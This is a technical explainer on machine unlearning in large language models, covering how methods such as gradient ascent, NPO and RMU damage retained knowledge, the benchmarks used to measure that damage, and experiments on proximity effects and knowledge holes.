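# Repairing the side effects of LLM unlearning with the geometry of retained activations

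## How unlearning changes a model's weights and why other knowledge suffers

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if part of its training data had never been there. In a large language model (LLM), that part may be a person's private details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Some of the pressure to unlearn is legal, since Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training (Ren, Xing and colleagues, *SoK*, a 2025 survey of the field). The forget set contains the examples whose information should be removed, and the retain set contains those on which the model should behave as before.

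The obvious way to unlearn a forget set is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. The retrained model has learned nothing from the deleted text, so researchers use it as the reference for every method that takes less compute. Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data end in different weights. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing weights that follow the same probability distribution as retrained weights, so matching a retrained model's outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

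Few developers can afford to retrain a modern LLM for every deletion request, and they cannot always combine requests into one run. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot serve both with one run. For some targets, retraining is not even possible, because a skill such as writing malware may draw on more documents than anyone can list.

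Developers could instead leave the weights alone and screen prompts for sensitive questions. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, judge that such screens do not scale as requests accumulate, and anyone else who has the weights can run the model without the screen. Most research therefore goes into approximate unlearning, which changes the finished model's weights through a short further training run. The source update is the weights after that run minus the weights before it.

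### From a forgetting loss to a weight update

Most of these runs minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget loss falls as the model unlearns the forget set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set, and the developer chooses its weight α. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common method, in which each step draws one forget example and one retain example and updates the model's weights to reduce both losses at once.

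Seven methods recur in the experiments on repairing side effects. The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the next-token loss on the forget set, which ordinary training would lower, and has no retain term. GradDiff (gradient difference) adds a retain term. The loss that both methods raise has no upper bound, and running either for too long leaves a model that produces gibberish.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) multiplies the ascent gradient by 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give a forget answer, and β is a small constant. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable, which slows the ascent. SimNPO replaces the comparison with the original model by using the answer's average log-probability per token and a fixed margin.

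At one chosen layer, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's activations for forget text towards a fixed random vector and keeps those for retain text near their original values. UNDIAL trains the model on an edited copy of its own predictions, in which the token to forget has a lower score. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) introduced WGA (weighted gradient ascent) and showed experimentally that plain gradient ascent removes targeted data more strongly than NPO does. WGA uses gradient ascent but gives each forget token a weight that falls as the model's confidence in it falls, so tokens the model has already forgotten contribute little to the update.

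It is unclear whether any of these methods erases information. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal, and RMU as suppression, which leaves the information in the model but keeps it from reaching the output. They also review evidence that many methods meant to remove information behave like suppression.

### What the updates cost, and what the measures can miss

Collateral damage is the loss of knowledge or ability outside the forget set that removing the target did not require. The MUSE benchmark, built by Lee and colleagues, shows how large it can be. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on BBC articles collected after that model's release, then tried to remove some of the articles and keep others. Because the base model had never seen any of them, fine-tuning it on the retain articles alone approximated full retraining with far less compute.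 A parallel test uses the Harry Potter novels as the forget set and a fan wiki about them as the retain set.

The first three columns below are ROUGE scores in per cent, which measure how much wording a model's output shares with a reference text. Verbatim recall compares the model's continuation of an article with the real one, and the two knowledge columns compare its answers to questions with reference answers. Privacy leakage should be near zero.

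| Model (MUSE, news articles) | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Knowledge, retain set | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| GradDiff | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 108.1 |
| NPO, no retain loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 |
| NPO with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8 |

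Without a retain loss, gradient ascent and NPO quickly destroyed all of the model's answers. Lee and colleagues stopped each run at the first epoch (one pass through the data) in which the retain score fell below the retrained model's, and by the end of that epoch no answers were left. A retain loss helps, though GradDiff, which uses one, still lost half of the retained knowledge. NPO with a retain loss kept almost three quarters of it, but the model still answered most questions about the articles it should have forgotten. These are 2024 results at a single learning rate, and careful tuning has since improved several of the methods.

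For *TOFU*, the most used benchmark, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. A model learns all 4,000 pairs by fine-tuning and must then forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Since the authors do not exist, the model can only have learned about them from the fine-tuning data. This control makes the benchmark less realistic. The model learns the facts in a few epochs of fine-tuning, whereas real knowledge comes from years of web text. The developer also receives the exact retain set, which Maini and colleagues concede would be hard to find in practice.

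WMDP and RWKU use ordinary released models, without first planting knowledge to remove. WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A low score means the model picks wrong answers, and Xu and colleagues point out that the test does not measure harmful action. RWKU targets famous real people and checks whether the model still knows facts closely related to them. It does not list the documents to forget, so there is no model retrained without them to compare against.

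Each measure has its own weakness. ROUGE counts the words an answer shares with the reference answer, regardless of meaning. For example, one reference answer in TOFU is a ten-word sentence stating that the invented novelist Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction. A model that repeats the sentence but replaces "historical fiction" with "romance" still matches eight of the ten words, so its wrong answer gets a recall of 0.8.

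Extraction strength, a stricter measure, is one minus the fraction of a text that the model must see before it reproduces the rest exactly. If the model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, the score is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. Dorna and colleagues compared twelve measures on 60 models, half of which had learned the target facts. They also tested how reliable each measure remained when they compressed unlearned models to 4-bit precision or briefly retrained them on the forget set. Extraction strength had the best combined result, 0.85 out of 1, against 0.70 for ROUGE. But it counts only exact wording, so a model that knows a fact and phrases it differently is scored as having forgotten it.

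Model utility, TOFU's summary of retained ability, is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: answer probability, ROUGE, and a preference for true over false answers, each measured on the retain set, on real authors and on world facts. A low score pulls down a harmonic mean more than an ordinary average, so eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 give 0.48 rather than 0.81. Even so, model utility can change little when the model loses much of what it should retain. In the baseline runs in *SAGE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), UNDIAL removed 5 per cent of the TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Model utility fell from 0.598 to 0.556, while extraction strength on the retain set fell from 0.736 to 0.232. A model that had never seen the authors scores 0.055 on extraction strength.

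The privacy leakage score uses membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's confidence whether a text was in its training data. MUSE measures how well the attack separates forget text from unseen text, then subtracts the retrained model's result and divides by it. Negative values mean that the forget text still looks familiar, and positive values mean that it looks abnormally unfamiliar, which also reveals that the model was trained on it. The score requires a retrained model, and a ruined model can still score well. In the table, gradient ascent has a leakage of 5.2 but a retained-knowledge score of zero. The underlying attacks are also fragile, with robustness scores between 0.48 and 0.57 in tests by Dorna and colleagues, compared with 0.79 for extraction strength.

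Evaluations that use WMDP usually check general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects. MMLU is so broad that if unlearning a virology topic damages related parts of immunology, only a handful of questions will detect it. The multiple-choice format can also hide damage, because choosing among four options is easier than producing an answer.

Rankings of unlearning methods are unstable because the many metrics in use are imperfect. Dorna and colleagues gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU and combined memorisation, privacy and utility into one score. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, close to the 0.58 of a model that never saw the forget set. GradDiff came last with 0.009, but when they left privacy out of the score, it came first with 0.87 because it forgets aggressively. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed work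 up to August 2026, likewise conclude that differences in targets and test protocols limit any ranking, and that broad utility scores can miss local damage. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes current solutions as immature, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) places the field in its early stages.

### Why the direction of an update matters

Why should an update computed from forget text disturb anything else? Most of an LLM's weights sit in matrices inside its attention and feed-forward blocks. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each matrix W receives a vector of numbers, the module input. Written as a row x, the input produces the output xW. After unlearning the matrix is W + Δ, where Δ is the update, with one row per input coordinate and one column per output coordinate. The output becomes

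x(W + Δ) = xW + xΔ

so the token's output moves by exactly xΔ. If xΔ is zero, the update does nothing to that token at that matrix, however large Δ may be.

In practice xΔ is seldom zero because of how training builds up Δ. For a single matrix, each forget token t contributes a product xₜᵀgₜ to the gradient, where xₜ is the token's input to the module and gₜ is a row vector for the direction in which its output should move. Plain gradient steps add up these products, so the output for a different token with input x changes by a sum of terms (x·xₜ)gₜ, one for every forget token. These terms all vanish only if x is orthogonal to every forget input. Texts on unrelated subjects still share grammar, common words and formatting, so their inputs overlap. Real updates don't follow this sum exactly, because the retain loss counteracts some of the movement and optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient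 coordinate by coordinate, but unlearning can still damage other knowledge through the shared directions.

If the rows of a matrix X are the module inputs from a body of retained text, the rows of XΔ are the changes in output. The sum of the squared entries of XΔ, written ‖XΔ‖², is the retained response. It measures how far the update moves this matrix's outputs on text where they should stay the same.

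The singular value decomposition makes this quantity readable. It factors X as UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are perpendicular directions of unit length in the input space, in order of how strongly the retained text uses them. The diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values σᵢ, and U, whose columns are also perpendicular unit vectors, records how the use of each direction is spread over the tokens. If one takes each token's component along vᵢ, squares it and adds over all tokens, the total is σᵢ², the energy of that direction. The Gram matrix XᵀX holds the same information in compact form. Its entries are products of pairs of input coordinates, summed over tokens, so its size depends on the width of the input and never on the amount of text. Because UᵀU is the identity matrix, XᵀX = VΣ²Vᵀ. Writing tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries,

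‖XΔ‖² = tr(ΔᵀXᵀXΔ) = tr(ΔᵀVΣ²VᵀΔ) = Σᵢ σᵢ² ‖vᵢᵀΔ‖²

The row vector vᵢᵀΔ is the part of the update that acts on direction i. The retained response is therefore the sum of the squared sizes of these parts, each weighted by the energy that retained text carries in that direction. Zhang and colleagues build on the point that an update's harm to retained abilities depends both on its norm and on whether it acts along the dominant input directions of those abilities. Someone with a sample of retained text can therefore correct a finished update without repeating the unlearning run.

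For example, suppose a module has two input coordinates and one output, and the retained text consists of two tokens with inputs (10, 0) and (0, 1). The directions v₁ and v₂ are then the coordinate axes, with energies 100 and 1. An update of (1, 3) changes the first token's output by 10 and the second's by 3, so the retained response is 10² + 3² = 109. The squared size of the update is 1² + 3² = 10. Only one tenth of that lies along v₁, but it causes 92 per cent of the response. An update of the same size would have a retained response of 1,000 if it lay entirely along v₁ and 10 if it lay entirely along v₂.

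Now take a forget token with module input (0.6, 0.8). The update changes its output by 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0, of which the second direction contributes 2.4. (This is the change itself, while the retained response is a sum of squares.) So in this example, the second direction, which retained text hardly uses, produces most of the forgetting, and the first produces most of the damage.

The identity is exact for one matrix with fixed inputs, but a real update alters many matrices at once, and a change in an early layer alters the inputs to later layers. The retained response also measures how far outputs move rather than how much error results. A large shift in one module may leave the final answer intact, while a small one may change it. Finally, the retained response is a total, so it gives more weight to whatever is common. The token (0, 1) contributes only 9 of the 109, yet its output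 moves by three times its input's length, whereas the output of (10, 0) moves by no more than its input's length. Knowledge that appears rarely in the retain sample can therefore suffer badly while adding little to the total, which is one reason to expect uneven damage.

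## How damage spreads from forgotten text to related text: the PreUnlearn experiment

If unlearning does its damage through shared input directions, the model's performance should drop most on text that resembles the forget set. Su, Shah and Le (2026) tested this in *PREUNLEARN* by unlearning 100 forget sets, one at a time, and measuring how each run affected performance on other topics.

Su and colleagues took passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A small separate model turned each passage into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of passages on similar subjects. A clustering algorithm grouped the passages into ten topics, and the researchers drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each topic. They unlearned every set from two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. They used the same settings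 for every forget set, so any difference in results between sets comes from the text.

Su and colleagues measured damage by perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before, so 1 means no change. They computed this ratio for the forget set, for other passages on the same topic, and for passages from the other nine topics.

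The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent. The accuracy columns come from a follow-up check in which the model answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the passages.

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 61.4 | 52.1 | 9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 3.6 |
| Distant topics | 2.42 | 59.0 | 56.2 | 2.9 |

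The average ratios followed the same order for both models and all three methods. So the damage weakens with distance from the forgotten text but extends beyond its topic.

The question-answering check supports this order, though less strongly than the perplexities do. The drops for the same topic and for distant topics differ by only 0.7 points, and the model still answered more than half of the questions about the passages it was meant to forget. Su and colleagues ran the check on only this model and method. The perplexity ratios they list beside it are slightly lower than their main figures (4.97, 3.49 and 2.31).

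Results varied far more by method than by topic. Gradient ascent raised Qwen's perplexity on the forget set by a factor of 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity by factors of only 1.05 to 1.65 across both models. The low end of that range is a 5 per cent rise, which is hardly any forgetting, so these two methods may have done less damage because they removed less.

The damage also depended on the choice of forget set. Unlearning some topics in Llama caused wider damage than unlearning others, and some topics were damaged more than others whichever topic was unlearned. It is hard to tell how large this variation is because Su and colleagues give 2.15 both as the spread between forget sets and as the gap between the forget set and distant topics, where it is 5.20 divided by 2.42.

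### Predicting the damage before unlearning

To compare runs that forgot by different amounts, Su and colleagues define the collateral damage ratio:

ρ = log(PPLₑ after / PPLₑ before) / log(PPL_f after / PPL_f before)

Here PPL is perplexity, e marks the evaluation passages and f the forget set. Log perplexity is the average loss per token, so ρ is the rise in loss on the evaluation passages divided by the rise on the forget set. A ρ of 0 means the loss on the evaluation passages did not rise, 1 means it rose as much as on the forget set, and above 1 means it rose more.

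If we treat the averages in the table as if they came from a single run, then for the same topic ρ = log 3.80 / log 5.20 = 1.335 / 1.649 = 0.81. The loss on related passages therefore rose 81 per cent as much as the loss on the forget set. For distant topics the figure was 54 per cent, so this setting of gradient ascent was closer to damaging the model in general than to removing chosen text.

Finding ρ this way takes a full unlearning run for every candidate forget set. Su and colleagues tried to predict it instead, from 80 features of each pair of forget set and evaluation set. The features describe the texts and their embeddings, including passage length, vocabulary variety, how tightly each set clusters, and where the two sets lie relative to each other. The predictor uses no gradients and no unlearned model.

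The strongest feature was the distance between the centroids (average embeddings) of the two sets, with less damage when they were farther apart. Forget sets of long, similar passages did more harm, while the properties of the evaluation set alone mattered less. But for Llama, a predictor using only centroid features ranked the damage less accurately than the full predictor for gradient ascent (a rank correlation of 0.43 against 0.54) and NPO (0.35 against 0.56). The two did equally well for UNDIAL.

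Su and colleagues compared ridge regression, which is linear, with random forests and boosted trees, which both combine many decision trees. They first trained each predictor on eight of nine topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this until every topic had been the test topic. They then tested on a tenth topic that they had kept out of this process. A developer has to choose a predictor before seeing the new topic, so the table shows results for the predictor that did best in the first test. R² is the share of the variation in ρ that the predictions explain.

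| Model and method | Best predictor in the first test | R², nine topics in turn | R², tenth topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | Random forest | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Llama, NPO | Boosted trees | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | Boosted trees | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | Random forest | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, NPO | Random forest | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | Boosted trees | 0.83 | 0.87 |

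Predictions for UNDIAL stayed accurate on the new topic. Those for gradient ascent lost much of their accuracy, although ridge regression would have reached 0.75 on Qwen. Ridge regression had come last in the first test, so a developer would have had no reason to pick it. These results also come from a single new topic, so they are weak evidence.

Su and colleagues recommend using the predictor to rank which forget sets to inspect first and which topics need extra retain data. But their figures for ranking quality conflict. They report a rank correlation of 0.93 for gradient ascent in one place and 0.54 for Llama in another, under the same test procedure. The higher figure fits better with an R² of 0.82, which implies a linear correlation of at least 0.9.

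### Why examples near the forget set suffer most

The embeddings in PreUnlearn come from a separate model, so they show that similar texts are damaged together but not why. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) work out why in models simple enough to solve exactly. They compare the unlearned model, example by example, with one retrained without the forget set. They use the term "localized collateral forgetting" for harm that retraining would not have caused and that is concentrated near the forget set.

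Their first case is linear regression, where the model predicts θ·x for an example with features x and the loss is the squared error. Suppose that a developer wants to forget one example, x_f, and runs T steps of gradient ascent on its loss with step size η. Let r_f be the prediction error on that example and r_q the error on a retained example x_q. Each step adds 2η·r_f·x_f to θ, which changes the two errors as follows:

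r_f → (1 + 2η‖x_f‖²) r_f

r_q → r_q + 2η (x_q·x_f) r_f

The error on the forgotten example grows exponentially, and at each step some of it passes to the retained example in proportion to the inner product x_q·x_f. Adding up the steps, squaring the error and averaging over random noise in the labels (with variance σ²) gives

excess loss ≈ (x_q·x_f)² · c · σ², where c = [((1 + 2η‖x_f‖²)ᵀ − 1) / ‖x_f‖²]²

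The superscript T here is the number of steps. Excess loss is the amount by which the loss exceeds that of the retrained model, and c is the same for every retained example. The approximation improves as the training set grows.

For example, let x_f have length 1, η = 0.05 and T = 10. Then c = (1.1¹⁰ − 1)² = 2.54. A retained example with an inner product of 0.8 has an excess loss of 0.64 × 2.54σ² = 1.63σ². With an inner product of 0.4, the excess loss is 0.41σ². Halving the inner product quarters the excess loss, and an orthogonal example has none to this approximation. The same kind of inner product, x·xₜ, determines how a forget token changes the output of a matrix in an LLM.

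Dolgova and Stich also analyse random labelling, which trains a classifier on arbitrary labels for the forget set. When there are several forgotten examples, the single direction x_f is replaced by their span, which is the set of all vectors formed by adding multiples of those examples. The random labels disturb x_q more when a larger part of it lies in the span, as long as the overall shrinking of the weights during training is small by comparison.

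### Why fine-tuning on retained examples is not enough

The usual remedy is to keep training on the retained examples during unlearning. Dolgova and Stich prove that a model trained this way can match the retrained model's predictions on all of those examples and still be wrong on new queries. The proof covers unlearning by random labelling in a logistic regression with at least as many features as examples, as the penalty on large weights goes to zero.

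A model with two features shows how this happens. It computes a score θ·x and predicts "yes" when the score is positive. The one retained example is (1, 0), with a score of 2, and the forgotten example is (0.6, 0.8).

- Retraining on the retained example alone gives θ = (2, 0), the smallest weights that fit it.
- Unlearning with random labels pushes the score of the forgotten example to 0, because "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Training on the retained example keeps its score at 2. Together these give θ = (2, −1.5).

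Both models give the retained example a score of 2. A new query, (0.6, 1), lies close to the forgotten example. The retrained model gives it 1.2 and predicts "yes", but the unlearned model gives it 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 and predicts "no". The retained example's second feature is 0, so it cannot correct that feature's weight, which the random labels alone determine.

A developer who checks only the examples used in the retain loss would see no damage in this case. Dolgova and Stich conclude that the forget set needs better targets than random labels. They train a small classifier on the retained examples nearest to the forget set and use its predictions as the targets.

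Their experiments use image classifiers, not language models. The main one removed half of the couch pictures from the training data of a classifier for 100 kinds of object. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the weights would have differed without the deleted examples, nearly matched retraining on the full test set, with 71.5 per cent accuracy against 72.1. On the remaining couch pictures, however, it scored 74.6 per cent, against 99.7 for retraining. With targets from the small classifier, accuracy on these pictures was 97.4 per cent.

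### Which losses count as damage

Retraining without the forget set can also make a model worse at related things, because it has fewer examples to learn from. The couch experiments show how to separate this legitimate loss from damage. The table gives accuracy on the couch pictures that stayed in the training data and on couch pictures from the test set.

| Model | Half deleted: retained couches (%) | Half deleted: new couches (%) | 90% deleted: retained couches (%) | 90% deleted: new couches (%) |
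|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.7 | 49.6 | 98.8 | 17.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 16.0 |

With 90 per cent of the couches deleted, even the retrained model recognises only 17.8 per cent of new ones. The model unlearned by gradient ascent recognises 16.0 per cent, which is almost as many. The damage from gradient ascent is on the retained couches, where the model scores 66 percentage points below the retrained one.

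A higher score isn't always better, either. In the same setting, a model that was only trained further on the retained images recognised 39.6 per cent of new couches, more than twice the retrained model's score. This suggests that the deleted pictures still influenced the further-trained model.

The same reasoning applies to text. If the forget set contains the only documents that explain some harmless fact, a retrained model would not know the fact, so losing it is not a fault of the unlearning method. For dangerous skills, it is harder to tell which losses are the method's fault. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) consider some loss on neighbouring topics unavoidable, because a model can rebuild a removed capability from pieces of harmless knowledge.

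PreUnlearn compares each unlearned model with the original, not with one retrained without the forgotten text, so its figures could include some loss that retraining would also cause. That share is probably small, because fifty passages are a tiny part of a modern model's training data and leaving them out is unlikely to multiply the perplexity of other Wikipedia topics by 2.42.

### The proximity effect in language models

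*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) gives more direct evidence that nearness matters inside a language model. Xu, Qu and colleagues measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set in the model's own representations, scaling the distance by how widely the forget set spreads in each direction. They then used ROUGE to measure how much the unlearned model's answers had drifted from the original model's. The answers drifted most on the retained examples closest to the forget set. This is the proximity effect, though here too the comparison is with the original model.

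The team also used the effect to reduce the damage. When training drew more often on the nearest retained examples, the score on questions about related facts rose from 61.6 to 67.7 with one reinforcement-learning algorithm and from 65.3 to 71.1 with another. The forgetting scores changed by no more than half a point. The team did not compare this with drawing more often on randomly chosen examples, so the gain may not come entirely from nearness. The distances changed by only 1.1 per cent on average during training, which is useful for any method that measures geometry only once.

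Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on a much larger scale. They started from 584 topics in WMDP's biology questions, found up to 1,000 related Wikipedia articles for each, and generated about 353,000 questions. All eight methods reduced accuracy the most near the target, and for nearly all of them accuracy recovered with distance. GradDiff was among the exceptions, with steep losses at every distance. For the two methods they tried on several model families, the curves of accuracy against distance were almost identical across families, so the pattern of damage seems to depend more on the method than on the model.

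Why should the linear-regression result carry over to such large models? Part of the answer lies in a first-order estimate from *Confess What You Know* (2026). One small step of gradient ascent raises the retained loss by about η times the inner product of the forget gradient and the retain gradient. Since each token contributes a product xᵀg to the gradient of a weight matrix, the inner product for a forget token t and a retained token s is

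(xₜ·xₛ)(gₜ·gₛ)

The first factor is the overlap between module inputs. The second compares the directions in which the two tokens' losses push the output. If the second factor is zero, even identical inputs cause no first-order damage, so closeness in input space makes damage possible but does not guarantee it.

Shared grammar can spread damage too. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) reports earlier work in which unlearning did the most damage to questions with syntax similar to the forgotten ones. For instance, forgetting when the Italian historian Benedetto Varchi was born may disturb the answer to when Donald Trump was born. In tests on personal data, *PrivUn* (2026) found that forgetting spread through shared representations, not social ties between people. In experiments in *Confess What You Know*, unlearning examples that the model had never learned damaged retained text far more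 than unlearning examples it had memorised.

Despite the proximity effect, a model can remember the neighbours of a text it has forgotten. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) found that language models that had unlearned one training example could usually still answer questions about similar ones. Rinberg and colleagues also saw much smaller losses on closely related questions than on the original WMDP questions. A method can therefore damage knowledge related to its target while leaving much of the unwanted knowledge there intact.

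Even a prompt that asks an unrelated question can come close to the forget set if it also contains text on the forgotten topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4 per cent on plain MMLU but 29.4 per cent with the WMDP question in front. Some of this fall may be ordinary distraction, but a model unlearned with their own method, which moves forget activations towards nearby retained ones, fell only from 56.6 to 43.0 per cent. In another test, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced gibberish when a preface mentioning biosecurity came before the same question.

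## Benign questions that unlearned models can no longer answer: the knowledge-hole tests

An unlearned model can also break down on a harmless question with no forgotten topic beside it. Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, asked a model that had unlearned texts on drugs and weapons how to tell whether a mushroom is edible. It replied with the word "here" over and over. They call a prompt a knowledge hole if it meets four conditions:

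- It is a valid, well-formed question.
- The original model answers it well.
- The unlearned model answers it badly.
- Nothing in the forget set answers it.

The last condition excludes intended forgetting from the count. A model that has unlearned instructions for building a pipe bomb should fail to give them, but it should still answer correctly when asked what farmers use potassium nitrate for.

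### How the questions are made

Ko and colleagues tested four unlearning methods. For RMU, they used a released version of the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr from which RMU's developers had removed knowledge of hazardous biology. They ran the other three themselves on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 50 harmful texts as the forget set, and stopped training when a classifier no longer found harmful answers to the forget prompts. GAKL combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's output probabilities on retained text. NPOGD adds an ordinary retain loss to NPO. LLMU uses gradient ascent and a retain loss, and trains the model to give irrelevant answers to forget prompts.

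Ko and colleagues call questions close to the forget set "adjacent". To create them, a language model picks four keywords from each harmful text and writes one safe question about each keyword. For example, it took "detonators" from the pipe-bomb text and asked about their use in controlled demolition. The 50 texts gave 200 questions. For RMU, 200 biology texts with five questions each gave 1,000. This step does not use the unlearned model.

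Keywords can't lead to failures on topics that nobody thought to check, so Ko and colleagues also trained a question writer, a Llama-2-7B model, by reinforcement learning. The writer turns a starting question, related to either the forget set or the retain set, into a new one. The unlearned model answers, and a judge (GPT-4o mini) sets the main part of the reward:

- 0 if the question is invalid
- 10 if the question is valid and the answer is gibberish
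- 0 to 9 for any other answer to a valid question, with more for worse answers

The writer also gets a bonus for questions that differ in wording and meaning, so it gains less by repeating one successful prompt. The probing is adaptive because the questions depend on the model under test. Every question that scored 10 during training went into a pool of "latent" questions.

GPT-4o mini then removed invalid questions and any that a text in the forget set could help answer. That left 161 adjacent questions for the three Mistral models but only 105 of RMU's 1,000, probably because the biology papers contain so much harmless material. After Ko and colleagues also thinned out near-duplicates, the latent sets held 75 questions for RMU and 300 to 350 for each of the other models.

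Neither filter checks that the original model answers well. Mistral averaged about 6 out of 10 on the latent questions, compared with 7.3 on the adjacent ones, so some latent questions may not be holes by the definition above.

### What the failure figures mean

The judge rated answers from 1 to 10, and a 1 usually meant an incomplete or gibberish answer. The table lists the share of answers that scored 1 alongside results on three standard benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of 10, and ARC-easy is a multiple-choice test of school science.

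| Method | Adjacent questions scoring 1 (%) | Latent questions scoring 1 (%) | MT-Bench, before → after | ARC-easy (%), before → after | MMLU (%), before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 38.5 | 89.4 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 79.9 → 69.2 | 53.5 → 51.2 |
| GAKL | 75.2 | 89.4 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 79.9 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 51.6 |
| NPOGD | 31.7 | 82.3 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 79.9 → 77.0 | 53.5 → 53.6 |
| RMU | 45.7 | 98.7 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 81.3 → 81.2 | 58.5 → 57.4 |

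The original models scored 1 on none of the adjacent questions and on at most 1 per cent of the latent ones.

The highest figure, 98.7 per cent, is 74 of RMU's 75 latent questions. Each question was included only because the model had already answered it with gibberish, so the retest shows that the failures are repeatable but not how common they are among ordinary questions. Measuring that would require testing the model on a random sample of users' questions.

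The adjacent questions did not go through this selection, so the figures of 31.7 to 75.2 per cent are true failure rates, though for questions few users ask, such as those about the natural sources of ricin.

Some of the latent failures are close to the target. The latent questions for the three Mistral models range over cooking, folklore and entertainment, but RMU's are nearly all about viruses, vaccines and related biology. This fits the finding that damage weakens with distance from the forget set.

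It is also unclear how much knowledge these models lost, because a model that can no longer write fluent, relevant answers may still hold the facts. The judge separately rated fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. On the latent questions, fluency fell from about 4.5 to between 1.0 and 1.3 for GAKL, NPOGD and RMU, so they had stopped producing sentences. LLMU kept a fluency of 2.7, but its relevance fell to 1.1. For example, its answer to a question about how to lose weight was that freedom smells as sweet as Cuban sugarcane.

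### Why standard benchmarks miss the damage

RMU is the clearest case of damage that the benchmarks missed. It lost one point on MMLU and almost nothing on ARC-easy, yet gave the worst possible answer to nearly half of the adjacent questions. MT-Bench did detect damage from LLMU and GAKL, whose scores fell by 24 and 18 per cent. All three Mistral models improved on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but its questions had served as their retain set.

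These runs trained only a small set of added weights. When Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU on all of the model's weights, the MT-Bench score barely changed (6.70 to 6.62), but the average adjacent score fell from 7.3 to 5.2 and the latent score from 6.3 to 2.4. Two other judge models gave similar results. The adjacent score had a large standard deviation of 2 between runs.

Part of the explanation is that many benchmarks are multiple-choice. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured damage on harmless text from the target's field as well as on general text. After NPO had removed hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose by a factor of about 10³⁰ on the harmless biology and computing text, but by only a tenth on general Wikipedia text. Accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to the target fell by just 16 per cent of its earlier value. So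 the model gave normal writing in these fields almost no probability, but could still choose the right option for most of the questions it had answered correctly before.

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked for damage inside the model. For each weight, they measured how much unlearning changed the average squared gradient, which indicates how strongly the loss on a text depends on that weight. NPO changed this more for the neighbouring text than for the forget text. Across twelve methods, however, the gap between the two kinds of text in this measure barely correlated (−0.13) with the gap in accuracy lost. Internal measurements can therefore flag a model for further testing, but they can't replace testing the model with questions.

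A fixed set of questions can reveal the damage if it includes the right kinds of question. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) removed facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on several kinds of harmless question. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| Kind of question | Example | Original | NPO | RMU |
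|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | When did assassins kill Julius Caesar? | 86 | 85 | 84 |
| Same sentence form | How many seconds did Usain Bolt take to finish? | 36 | 26 | 34 |
| Shared word | How deep is Challenger Deep? | 70 | 58 | 56 |
| Same object | When did the shuttle Challenger first fly? | 44 | 16 | 0 |
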